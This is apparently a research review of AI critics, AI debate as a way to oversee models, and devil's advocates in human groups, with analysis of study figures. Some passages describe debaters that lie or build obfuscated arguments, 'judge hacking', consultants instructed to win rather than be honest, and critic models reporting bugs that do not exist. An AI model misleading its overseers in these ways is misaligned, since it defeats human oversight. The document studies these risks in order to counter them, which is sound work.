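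This matters most when a summary is good, because the model produced critiques of every summary, even a perfect one. Reviewers found fault with 54% of the model's own summaries when working alone and 78% when given its critiques, and the summaries' average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Nobody checked whether the criticisms of these summaries were valid, so it is unclear how much of the drop was justified.

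In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The models also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a reviewer into a mistake she would otherwise have avoided. Reviewers who worked with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so people can filter out some bad criticism. Filtering is probably easier with code than with most other output, because a programmer can often run the code to check whether a reported bug is real.

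### What a reply can add

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They assume that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A debater who invents a figure has to keep defending it and keep the rest of its case consistent with it, while its opponent only has to expose one false step. The opponent points the judge to that step, so she doesn't have to find it herself. With the false claim about Brazil's share of South Americans, for example, the opponent can tell her which two figures to divide.

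This reasoning assumes that the judge can carry out the check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes two ways a check can fail. The check may let a false claim through even when the person does everything correctly, or the person may carry it out incorrectly. An opponent can suggest a better check, but a judge who doesn't understand the subject may still make mistakes in carrying it out.

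The dishonest side can also reply by accusing the honest side of inventing things, and a judge who can't settle the dispute has only two confident texts to compare. It can also make what theorists call an obfuscated argument, one so long and complicated that the honest side can't find the faulty step. If judges share a bias, a debater trained to win may learn to exploit it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) calls this judge hacking.

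Judges may also fail when the system they oversee is much more capable than they are. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues on four games in which a weaker AI system oversees a stronger one. For a given gap in ability, debate succeeded most often among the procedures tested, but every procedure became less successful as the overseen system grew stronger.

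### Early debates about a hidden text

The first experiments with human judges used hard reading-comprehension questions. In two studies from 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that one or two turns of debate did not make judges more accurate. In *Debate helps supervise unreliable experts* (2023), however, Michael and colleagues let debaters read a text that the judge could not. They found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which the judge could only question a single expert arguing for an assigned answer.

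Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (2024). Human judges were up to 88% accurate, and they did better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. Persuasiveness seems to have the opposite effect in consultancy. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes research in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. In Michael and colleagues' human consultancies, judges made many of their mistakes because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent who has read the same text can point to what the consultant left out.

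These successes may depend on the hidden text. The debaters had information the judge needed, and debate drew it out. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used AI judges and found that debate did not consistently beat answering directly when the debaters had no such private information. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped a weaker judge only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

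### Debates about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on a subject people already had opinions about. The researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work.

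The judges assessed claims such as "Pregnant women with coronavirus are at an increased risk of severe illness". They answered true or false and rated their confidence, then either read a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or questioned a single GPT-4o consultant. Both procedures lasted three rounds, and judges could comment or ask questions in each. Afterwards they answered again. The AI systems could cite real web sources, including unreliable ones that supported false answers, but judges had to rely on what the systems told them. A session took about 11 minutes.

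The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each procedure. The table gives the percentage of right answers before and after.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges were 10 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues report that this advantage was larger for judges with mainstream views (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points, not statistically significant). But debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The advantage differed because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate. A direct test of whether the procedure's effect depended on judges' views was not significant (p = 0.13).

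The sceptics' first answers were also nearly as accurate as everyone else's. Many of the claims were about details that a person's general view of the pandemic doesn't settle, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The study is therefore weaker evidence about changing sceptics' minds on the pandemic than its division into two groups might suggest.

Debate did better than consultancy mainly because fewer judges abandoned right answers. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates. Judges who started out wrong were not significantly more likely to correct themselves in a debate than in a consultancy, regardless of their initial confidence.

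Judges' confidence also became a better guide to their accuracy after debate. Debate improved their Brier score, where lower is better, from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. After questioning a consultant, judges would have scored better (0.25) by always stating 50% confidence. Judges were still overconfident after debate, especially when they stated more than 80% confidence.

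The comparison between debate and consultancy has a serious weakness, because the researchers did not assign judges at random. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges therefore had more practice, and they may have been better at weighing arguments in general. Their first answers were hardly more accurate, so they probably didn't know much more about the claims. The improvement within the debate sessions doesn't depend on this comparison, but the study had no control group that spent another 11 minutes thinking without a debate.

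### When nobody answers a wrong critic

The consultancy sessions also show how a fluent critic can affect judges when no one rebuts it. The consultant argued for a randomly chosen side, so it sometimes opposed judges who were already right.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant's side | Sessions | Judges right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% |
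| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

About half of the judges who started with the right answer gave it up when a consultant argued for the wrong one. Among mainstream judges, 39.5% kept the right answer, compared with 60.9% of sceptics.

One judge, a sceptic, began 75% confident in a true claim about air conditioning carrying droplets of the virus. The consultant argued that the claim was false. It mentioned a restaurant outbreak in China where air conditioning might have helped spread droplets, but blamed the direction of the airflow and "not the air conditioning itself". The judge asked whether air conditioners recirculate air that may contain the virus. The consultant agreed that they do, then repeated that poor ventilation was the real problem. The judge finished 100% confident that the claim was false. An opponent could have pointed out that the air conditioner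 was producing the airflow.

The consultant's correct objections changed the minds of 74.7% of the judges who had started out wrong, while its incorrect objections misled 50.7% of those who had started out right. But more judges had started out right, so its objections corrected 62 answers and made 71 right answers wrong. At these rates, a critic that objected to every first answer would lower accuracy whenever people were already right more than about 60% of the time (74.7 / (74.7 + 50.7)).

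### Consultancy is not an ordinary assistant

A consultant that argues for a random side is right about half the time, and most people use AI systems that are right more often. Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore doesn't show that debate would beat a normal assistant.

The table above allows a rough comparison. Judges ended up agreeing with the consultant in 83.9% of the sessions in which it was right and in 62.6% of those in which it was wrong. If people reacted in the same way to an adviser that was right with probability p, their accuracy would be

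0.839 × p + 0.374 × (1 − p)

People would match the 70.1% accuracy they reached after debate if the adviser were right about 70% of the time, and they would be right about 79% of the time if it were right 90% of the time. So on claims like these, a reasonably accurate assistant might help people judge more accurately than a debate in which they can't tell which answer the AI system would have given.

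People may not react in the same way. The consultant's instructions made winning the primary objective, "not absolute honesty". An assistant that makes an honest mistake may include facts that reveal it, as did some explanations of wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment. It might also be wrong mostly on the hardest claims, where judges would be least able to notice.

Consultancy is a better comparison if the concern is that an AI system will deliberately mislead people. Nobody would then know how often the system was right, and a developer would want a procedure that still worked when it argued for something false. Researchers disagree about how useful consultancy is as a baseline even for this purpose, and *Confirmation bias* cites a critique that proposes measuring how much a procedure rewards truth-telling over deception.

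Consultancy also differs from debate in two ways, since the judge hears only one side and nobody rebuts it. Double consultancy can separate these differences by giving the judge a case for each answer without having the two advocates respond to each other. According to *Confirmation bias*, it was the strongest of the simpler procedures in one set of experiments with models trained to debate. Rahman and colleagues did not include it, so their results can't show whether judges benefited from the rebuttals or only from seeing both sides.

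### Debates about unfamiliar technology

Carro and colleagues chose subjects that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. They analysed 507 human judgements from five experiments. The debaters and the consultant were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, and they had no hidden text to draw on. Each participant chose between two statements, read one debate or questioned one consultant, and then chose again. The researchers asked participants not to look anything up.

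In one debate, one debater defended the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other defended the false statement that it supported research into such flights and then concluded that they were not viable. The first debater cited Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976. The second replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist. A judge who had heard of Concorde could easily decide between them, but one who hadn't would have to guess which debater was making things up.

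In the main debate experiment, with 92 people, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In the consultancy experiment, with 80 people, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). Consultancy still raised average confidence more than debate did, from 57 to 73 out of 100 versus from 58 to 68.

After the debate, 19 of the 54 people who had been wrong switched to the right statement, while only 4 of the 38 who had been right switched to the wrong one. The debate group started well below 50% accuracy, but it is unlikely to have improved just because people with unlucky first guesses guessed again, since the two rates should then have been similar. They were similar in the consultancy group, where 16 of 39 wrong judges and 18 of 41 right ones changed their answers, so the consultant was about equally persuasive in both directions.

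Accuracy after debate was still only 57.6%. With 92 people, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so this is not clearly better than guessing or than the 48.8% in the consultancy group, although the debate group improved more. People who began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never worked reliably, improved from 20.0% to only 44.4%.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether what judges learned from a debate helped them answer a different question on the same topic. Accuracy on the new question was 58.4%, not significantly above chance.

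Debates had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading them. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but the change was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The AI judges probably knew many of the facts already, while the human judges did not. This fits the earlier results with hidden texts, except that here the debaters' private information was their general knowledge.

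### Combining several judges

Human judges were most accurate when their votes were combined. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people who had already judged debates individually into 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate. A simple majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. With both methods, the gain from before to after the debate was significant (p = 0.028).

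Weighting votes by confidence made little difference compared with a simple majority, since 65.3% is 47 of the 72 groups and 62.5% is 45. Voting itself matters more, because judges' separate mistakes partly cancel out when each judge is right more often than not. If three people are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 65% of the time. Voting makes the result worse when most individuals are wrong, so it would not correct for a debate that misled people. The groups reuse judgements from the debate experiments, so they are not independent evidence that debate works.

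Confident judges may deserve more weight, at least after a debate. When Carro and colleagues kept only the judgements with a confidence of 85 or more, accuracy was 75.0%, compared with 61.3% for all judgements in that analysis. Only 27.6% of the judgements met that threshold. An organisation could accept the confident verdicts and send the rest to experts, if it could afford expert review for nearly three quarters of its cases.

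### Debaters with assigned sides

In both recent studies, the researchers assigned the debaters their sides. Carro and colleagues also required each debater to keep to a consistent line of argument, because they were concerned that models trained to be truthful would otherwise drift towards the same position in different words.

It is unclear whether the judges knew that the debaters had been assigned their sides. Carro and colleagues' debate screen showed which statement each debater would argue for, but not that someone else had made the choice. Rahman and colleagues mention that their interface included guidelines on interpreting the arguments, but they don't say whether these explained the assignment. Judges may have guessed it from the format, since two AI systems that always take opposite sides look like participants in an exercise. Neither study compared judges who knew about the assignment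 with judges who didn't, so the results can't show whether knowing affected how sincere the debaters seemed.

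## Devil's advocates and minority dissent in groups

Members of juries, hospital teams and company boards may accept a wrong answer partly because the others already seem to accept it. *Exposure to Dissent and Recall of Information* (Nemeth, Mayseless and colleagues, 1990) traces the study of this pressure to Muzafer Sherif's work in the 1930s and Solomon Asch's in the 1950s. Both showed that a majority can draw people towards its position even when that position is clearly wrong. Some people go along because they assume the majority knows better, and others because they fear rejection. A group whose members care more about agreeing than about checking alternatives can fall into groupthink.

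Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, cite an earlier experiment of theirs in which groups overrelied on an AI system more than individuals did. They suggest that some members start from the AI's answer and others then go along with the group or avoid an argument. A critic in a group can therefore challenge the AI's answer or the majority's.

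### Procedures for disagreement

Managers used organised disagreement long before they had AI advice. In devil's advocacy, someone criticises the group's favoured plan without having to offer another. In dialectical inquiry, someone also develops an opposing plan from different assumptions, and the group hears both plans debated. If a board wants to open a factory abroad, for example, a devil's advocate would list the plan's weaknesses. With dialectical inquiry, the board would also hear a case for expanding at home, based on the assumption that foreign demand will fall. Minority dissent needs no procedure, because one or a few members disagree with the rest on their own initiative.

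In a laboratory experiment published in 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with ordinary discussion aimed at consensus. Both procedures led to recommendations and underlying assumptions that were rated higher in quality than those of the consensus groups, and dialectical inquiry led to higher-rated assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more eager to keep working together.

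A high rating is weaker evidence of a good decision than a correct answer is, because raters may reward a recommendation for discussing more risks. These procedures make groups discuss more risks, which does not necessarily lead to a better choice.

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, cite Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis for the general finding that techniques such as devil's advocacy improve group decisions. They doubt that disagreement is always the cause, since the techniques also structure the discussion. A group that has to write down its assumptions and set aside time for objections might decide better even if the objections were poor.

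### Why a mistaken minority might help

Early research on dissenting minorities tested whether they could win people over. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and colleagues had two members of each six-person group call blue slides green. When the two did so every time, the other four also answered "green" about 8% of the time. When the two sometimes answered "blue", they had no influence.

A minority may also persuade people who don't admit it. In a study by Nemeth and Wachtler, groups discussed how much compensation to award for an injury, and one member argued for less than the others. Nobody lowered their figure during the discussion, but their private judgements shifted. An experiment that records only a group's announced decision can miss this kind of influence.

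Charlan Nemeth's theory is about how people think after they hear dissent, whether or not they change sides. Disagreeing with a majority is stressful, and people tend to assume the majority is right, so they look at the problem from its point of view and consider only two answers, the majority's and their own. A minority is less threatening, and people tend to assume it is wrong. According to Nemeth, this leaves them freer to look at the problem from several sides, so they may find a good answer that neither they nor the minority had proposed.

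In a 1987 experiment, Nemeth and Kwan showed people strings of letters such as "tNOWap" and asked for the first three-letter word they noticed, which was always the one in capitals ("NOW"). The participants then learned that either a minority or a majority had read the capitals backwards ("WON"). Later they had to find as many words as they could in other strings. Those who had heard about a minority read forwards, backwards and in mixed order, and found more words. Those who had heard about a majority found more words by reading backwards but fewer by other methods, so they did no better than people who had heard of no dissent.

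### Dissent and memory

Nemeth and colleagues (1990) tested whether the same thing happens with memory. In the first of two experiments, 66 female students in groups of four heard three lists of 14 words and wrote down the first category they noticed in each. Every list began and ended with two names of fruit, so almost everyone wrote "fruits".

The researchers then gave most participants false feedback about the group. Some heard that one person had noticed birds first and the other three had noticed fruits first. Others heard that three people had noticed birds first, which put the participant in a minority of one. The feedback covered either the first list only or all three lists. Everyone then heard all 42 words again in random order and wrote down as many as they could remember. They did the same with 30 new words from other categories.

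| Feedback | Recall of the 42 words | Recall of the 30 new words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 54% |
| One person dissented, on one list | 54% | 62% |
| One person dissented, on all three lists | 60% | 63% |
| Three people dissented, on one list | 51% | 56% |
| Three people dissented, on all three lists | 39% | 51% |

Compared with people who had no feedback, those who learned of a lone dissenter on all three lists remembered significantly more of the original words, and those who learned of a dissenting majority on all three remembered significantly fewer. Dissent on only one list made no significant difference for these words. People did better on the new words after learning of a lone dissenter on either one list or three.

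The students in the majority might have remembered more because two other people had agreed with them, which could have improved their mood. The second experiment, with 91 students, tested this by telling one group that everyone had noticed fruits first. That group recalled 45% of the words, averaged over the two lists, compared with 48% for students who got no feedback, so agreement alone did not help.

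This experiment also varied whether the dissenter kept to her position. People recalled 54% of the words when she named birds every time, but 45% when she named fruits on the second list, as the majority did. When she switched to tools instead, recall was not significantly better than with no feedback. The benefit of consistent dissent is less certain here than in the first experiment, because the reported difference from the group without feedback is significant only in a one-sided test, which doesn't allow for the possibility that dissent makes recall worse.

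Remembering more words also doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions, and participants in the study did not have to make any. Nor was the dissenter wrong, since a person can notice birds first. The study supports Nemeth's claim that dissent makes people take in more information, but it doesn't show whether they would use that information well.

### Dissent and better decisions

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues similarly object to much of the research on dissent, because a group that has more ideas or exchanges more information doesn't necessarily make better choices. They therefore designed a task with a best answer, in which students acted as a committee choosing one of four pilots for an airline.

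Each candidate had ten attributes. The best candidate had seven good and three bad, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But each member of a three-person group saw only six attributes per candidate. Among those six, the best candidate had three good and three bad, while each of the others had four good and two bad. Members could identify the best candidate only by pooling what they had read, a setup psychologists call a hidden profile. In pretests, 87% of people with all the information chose the best candidate, compared with 11% of those who saw one member's share.

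After reading their own sheets, the students wrote down which candidate they preferred. The researchers used these preferences to form groups whose members agreed or disagreed. They told each group that one candidate was clearly the best and that the decision had to be unanimous.

| Members' preferences before discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
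| Disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 62% |
| Full information for every member | 19 | 100% |

Disagreement helped even when every member was wrong, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.044), and about three quarters of these groups still chose the wrong candidate. Having one member who was right helped much more. Groups split two against one chose correctly about as often (44%) as groups whose three members all preferred different candidates (43%).

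Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the available information, compared with about 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. One group that agreed chose its candidate without mentioning any attributes. The statistical analysis suggests that disagreement worked by getting groups to talk more about the best candidate. When nobody had preferred that candidate, this happened mostly because members discussed all the candidates for longer.

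The researchers could not assign preferences at random, so a student who liked the best candidate after seeing only a mixed set of attributes may have been better at judging pilots, or more stubborn, and either trait could account for part of the 62%. The instructions probably helped too, because a group that knows there is a right answer has a reason to keep looking for it.

Earlier results were less favourable. When Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced hidden profiles in 1985, groups given conflicting information did no better than groups given information that favoured one wrong option; 12% of the former chose correctly, compared with 24% of the latter. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues argue that the study hardly tested disagreement, because at most 15 of its 57 groups had the intended pattern of preferences. In a 2002 experiment by several of the same researchers, 5% of groups with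 a single dissenter solved the problem, compared with 50% of groups in which all three members preferred different options. But there were only three options, so one member of each group in which all three differed was always right.

In a hidden profile, each group member has facts that the others need. An outside critic that has read only the shared material can't supply those facts, but it might get members to mention them if its objections keep the group from deciding too soon.

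De Dreu and West reported in 2001 that work teams with more minority dissent produced more innovations, but only when members participated heavily in decisions. This fits the pilot experiment, since a member whom nobody consults can't contribute the facts that only she has. But producing more innovations isn't the same as making correct decisions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also point out that such studies measure dissent by asking people to recall it. Team members who believe that open argument leads to success may remember more argument in a successful team.

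### A language model joins the group

Chiang and colleagues tested whether an artificial devil's advocate could improve how groups use AI advice. Their 350 participants worked online in 120 groups that started with three members each, though some groups lost one. They predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, using eight facts about each, such as age, race, current charge and number of earlier crimes.

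Each person first made a prediction alone. The group then saw the prediction of an AI model called RiskComp and discussed the case in a chat window. Members could then change their predictions, and the majority's final prediction became the group's decision. Every member earned a 40-cent bonus for each correct group decision.

The researchers gave RiskComp a blind spot by removing Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier crimes from its training data. It was right on 37.5% of cases involving such defendants and 62.5% of the others. Each group judged two blind-spot cases and six others, so RiskComp was right about 56% of the time on average. Participants had practised on eight cases, none from the blind spot, in which it was right 75% of the time, so they had reason to trust it too much.

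Some groups had no critic. In the others, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo played a devil's advocate, which appeared in the chat as a red skull. The researchers told these participants that it would join the discussion to encourage critical argument. They varied two features:

- **Target.** The critic opposed either RiskComp's prediction or the prediction that most members had made at the start.
- **Interactivity.** One version posted three short objections at the start and then stopped. The other followed the chat and decided after each message whether to reply. It replied only if the message gave an analysis of the case that supported the prediction it was supposed to oppose.

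This rule makes the interactive critic more selective. A critic of RiskComp responds only when someone defends RiskComp's prediction, whereas the other version objects in every case.

| Critic's target | When it spoke | Groups | Difference from groups with no critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiskComp's prediction | At the start | 28 | Accepted right predictions slightly more often (p = 0.062) |
| RiskComp's prediction | During the discussion | 28 | More accurate decisions (p = 0.047) |
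| The majority's prediction | At the start | 23 | No significant difference |
| The majority's prediction | During the discussion | 17 | No significant difference |

Only the interactive critic of RiskComp significantly improved accuracy. Because groups judged different cases, the researchers measured accuracy in standard deviations, and the gain was 0.135 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269). The standard deviation of a yes-or-no decision can't exceed 50 percentage points, so the gain was at most about seven points, or roughly one extra correct decision in every 16 cases.

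None of the critics significantly reduced overreliance. Groups accepted wrong predictions somewhat less often with an interactive critic than with one that spoke only at the start, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.063).

Chiang and colleagues reasonably interpret the gain in accuracy as more appropriate reliance, but the data don't establish whether groups accepted more right predictions or rejected more wrong ones. The gain is also uncertain, because the researchers compared four critics with the control group on three measures and found only one significant result, with a p-value just under 0.05. With 12 comparisons, they could expect about 0.6 significant results by chance alone (12 × 0.05).

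The improvement also came mainly from cases for which RiskComp had suitable training data. In cases without such data, where groups most needed a warning, the reduction in overreliance was too unreliable to count as a finding. The language model received only RiskComp's predictions, and the researchers suggest that it might have done better with information about the training data.

### Opposing the AI or the majority

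Chiang and colleagues suggest two reasons why opposing RiskComp helped but opposing the majority did not. First, the language model's arguments may not have been creative or persuasive enough to move a majority. They cite research in which assigned dissent worked less well than genuine dissent. Second, criticism of the group may have made people less confident and less willing to talk. With the interactive critics, discussions were shorter when the target was the majority.

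Another possible reason lies in the task. When the majority and RiskComp agree, both kinds of critic argue for the same answer. When the majority and RiskComp disagree, a critic of the majority has to argue for RiskComp's prediction, which pushes the group towards the AI, while a critic of RiskComp supports what most members already think. A critic of the majority can therefore increase overreliance when the group had noticed that the AI was wrong. It could also correct the group when RiskComp was right, but RiskComp was right only slightly more than half the time.

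The difference between the two targets was not quite significant (p = 0.064), and only 17 groups worked with the interactive critic of the majority. The analysis includes only people who completed all the tasks, and the researchers didn't ask the others why they left. If some critics annoyed people into leaving, the remaining groups would not be fully comparable.

### More discussion and less satisfaction

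The interactive critic of RiskComp increased discussion, as disagreement did in the pilot experiment. Members of groups with this critic wrote about 198 more words than members of groups without a critic. In the chat logs, interactive critics sometimes invited quiet members to speak or corrected a misreading, for example by noting that a 21-year-old defendant was not a juvenile.

Yet the groups that made the most accurate decisions rated their own performance lowest. They also rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.82 out of 5, compared with 4.41 in groups without a critic. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan had found similar dissatisfaction in groups with human devil's advocates. An organisation that relied on staff ratings of its meetings might well remove a critic that was improving its decisions.

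Participants did not seem to blame the critic. They rated the interactive versions higher for quality and collaboration than the versions that spoke only at the start, and the critics did not noticeably increase most aspects of perceived workload. Some participants lost patience when the critic repeated itself or asked about facts missing from the defendant's profile. In one group, the critic suggested considering that the current charge was only a minor battery offence. A member pointed to the man's 19 earlier crimes and replied that there was "no time to rethink". GPT-3.5-turbo is now an old model, and its replies often arrived after the conversation had moved on. A current model might irritate people less, but it would probably also argue better for wrong answers.

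### Contrarian teammates and moral questions

Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2026), in *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, made a newer model, GPT-5, a group member with a contrarian personality. They asked 217 university students whether a self-driving car in an accident should put its passengers first, protect pedestrians or treat all lives equally.

The students worked in 93 groups of three, 31 of which were all human. In the other groups, one member was a chatbot. It supported its teammates and sought consensus in 29 groups, and questioned their ideas and raised alternatives in 33. The researchers didn't reveal that it was an AI until the end, and they made its language slightly imperfect so that it would seem human.

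Contrarian chatbots modestly widened the range of moral considerations people raised, roughly as Nemeth's theory predicts. But it was the supportive chatbots that led people to make more claims with both reasons and qualifications than all-human groups did. Groups with either chatbot also stayed closer to the topic. Final choices rarely changed and depended mostly on people's initial views.

These results describe only the discussion. The question has no agreed right answer, so the experiment can't show whether a contrarian chatbot helps people decide better. It also can't show whether one reduces overreliance, because participants received no AI recommendation. Groups with a chatbot had one fewer human than the others, which could change a conversation regardless of what the chatbot said. The comparison between the two chatbot personalities avoids this problem, and it suggests that people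 can improve their arguments without facing opposition, at least when someone encourages them to give reasons.

### Speaking for outnumbered members

A critic can also pass on disagreement that group members are afraid to voice. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets a member who disagrees with the majority send a private message to a language model, which rewords it and presents it to the group as its own view. In the paper's example, a team is discussing whom to promote to leader, and a member in the minority can object to the favourite anonymously.

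The model posts a message after about every eight human messages. If it has received no private objection, it writes a counterargument itself, starting with some sympathy for the other side, followed by questions. Another part of the software compares each new message with earlier ones to prevent the kind of repetition that annoyed participants in Chiang and colleagues' study.

This design could address a weakness of an ordinary artificial critic, which has only the information its designers give it. A member's private message might contain a fact that nobody else has, such as a problem on the favourite's last project, and the pilot experiment suggests that groups choose better when such facts are shared. However, the software also conceals whether any members disagree, and how many. Colleagues may dismiss an objection as a routine comment from a machine when they would have taken it seriously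 from someone who had worked with the favourite.

Lee and colleagues describe the system but do not test it on groups. They warn that passing on minority opinions without checking them could introduce new biases. A hidden profile task would be a good first test, because researchers could count how many unshared facts reached the group through the model and see whether the group chose the best candidate.

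## Assigned and genuine disagreement between people

In 1587 the Catholic Church created the office of devil's advocate, whose holder argued against each candidate for sainthood regardless of his own opinion. The Church abolished the traditional role in 1983, but when it considered Mother Teresa it heard from Christopher Hitchens, a writer who had publicly called her a fraud. The Church judged his argument irrelevant, but Charlan Nemeth, who tells this story in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions*, suspects that it led to closer scrutiny of the evidence. In two experiments, she tested whether an objection still has this kind of effect when the person making it has been told to object.

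### The same arguments from two kinds of dissenter

Nemeth began the first experiment in 1998 with three graduate students. Participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing one of eight bands from "$1 to $75,000" up to "over $525,000". Nemeth had pretested the case and knew people would favour a low sum. All participants started below $150,000.

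Each participant thought she was reading the other members' arguments, but the researchers had written them all in advance. On the first ballot she learned that two of the others agreed with her. The remaining member, person B, agreed too, argued for high compensation as her own opinion, or argued for it because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in the last two cases.

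Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted how many thoughts were the participant's own rather than paraphrases of the case or of other people's comments, and recorded whether they favoured the participant's position or considered both sides. People who had faced genuine dissent had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides fairly evenly. People who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original position.

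Nemeth concludes that a devil's advocate can backfire by leading people to convince themselves that they were right all along. The comparison she describes doesn't quite establish this, because it shows that people defended their position more against a devil's advocate than against genuine dissent. A backfire would mean that they defended it more than people who faced no dissent. She also gives the direction of the differences but not their size, so it is hard to tell how much less effective an assigned objection is than a genuine one.

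The two kinds of dissent also differed in what the participant knew about the group's opinions. When B argued for high compensation as her own opinion, the participant knew that the group was split three to one. When B was a devil's advocate, nobody knew her real opinion, and the participant could reasonably assume that all four agreed. The participant may have defended her position because she thought it was unanimous, rather than because she found role-playing unconvincing.

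### An advocate who believes what she argues

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared a genuine dissenter with three devil's advocates. Participants knew that one advocate believed the view she had to argue and that another believed the opposite. They didn't know what the third believed.

Groups of four discussed a management problem by computer for eight rounds. The dissenter, an accomplice of the researchers, typed the same scripted comments in every condition. Participants then wrote as many solutions as they could, and the researchers scored their number and quality.

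People who faced the genuine dissenter produced more solutions, and more creative ones, than people who faced any of the advocates. The three advocates did not differ significantly on any measure, even though one was known to believe her own arguments and another was known to reject them. Nemeth writes that almost everyone had expected the advocate's real view to matter.

This result casts doubt on the idea that genuine dissent works better because it seems more sincere. The advocate who was known to agree with her script should have seemed as sincere as the genuine dissenter, since the only difference was that someone had asked her to argue it. Either the request itself made her dissent less effective, or participants doubted that she really held the view once she had been assigned to argue it.

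The evidence that genuine dissent did better is stronger than the evidence that the three advocates were equally ineffective, since an experiment can easily miss a small difference among the advocates. All four groups in the comparison faced some dissent, so it doesn't show whether a devil's advocate is better than no dissent.

### Groups that really disagree

In Nemeth's experiments, the researchers controlled every word and changed only what participants knew about the speaker. Other researchers have compared groups that have a devil's advocate with groups whose members really disagree. That is a different test, because people who really disagree don't follow a script and may raise different arguments, know different facts and keep objecting for longer.

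Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied how groups look for information. A board that leans towards a takeover, for example, might ask only for reports by people who expect it to succeed. Earlier work by Schulz-Hardt, Frey and colleagues had found that this bias towards supporting information grew stronger as more members chose the same option before the discussion. In the 2002 study, the researchers replicated the finding with managers.

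The 2002 experiment involved 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations. The researchers asked what each person preferred, then formed 67 groups of three in which either everyone agreed or one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate, which made four combinations with about 17 groups each.

The same researchers found that devil's advocacy reduced the biased search, but less than real disagreement did. In their analysis, confidence was important in explaining this difference. People who know that their whole group agrees tend to feel sure of their choice, and a group that feels sure looks for support. A devil's advocate raises objections, but the members still know that they all agree. This explanation is plausible, but the statistical analysis can't rule out that something else about split groups both lowered confidence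 and widened the search.

*The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment in group decision making* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) used nearly the same design to study escalation of commitment, the tendency to continue with a losing course of action or put even more into it. Participants first said individually how they would divide money between two alternatives. The researchers then formed groups of three whose members agreed or disagreed, and made one member of some groups a devil's advocate. Over a series of decisions, escalation fell in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate.

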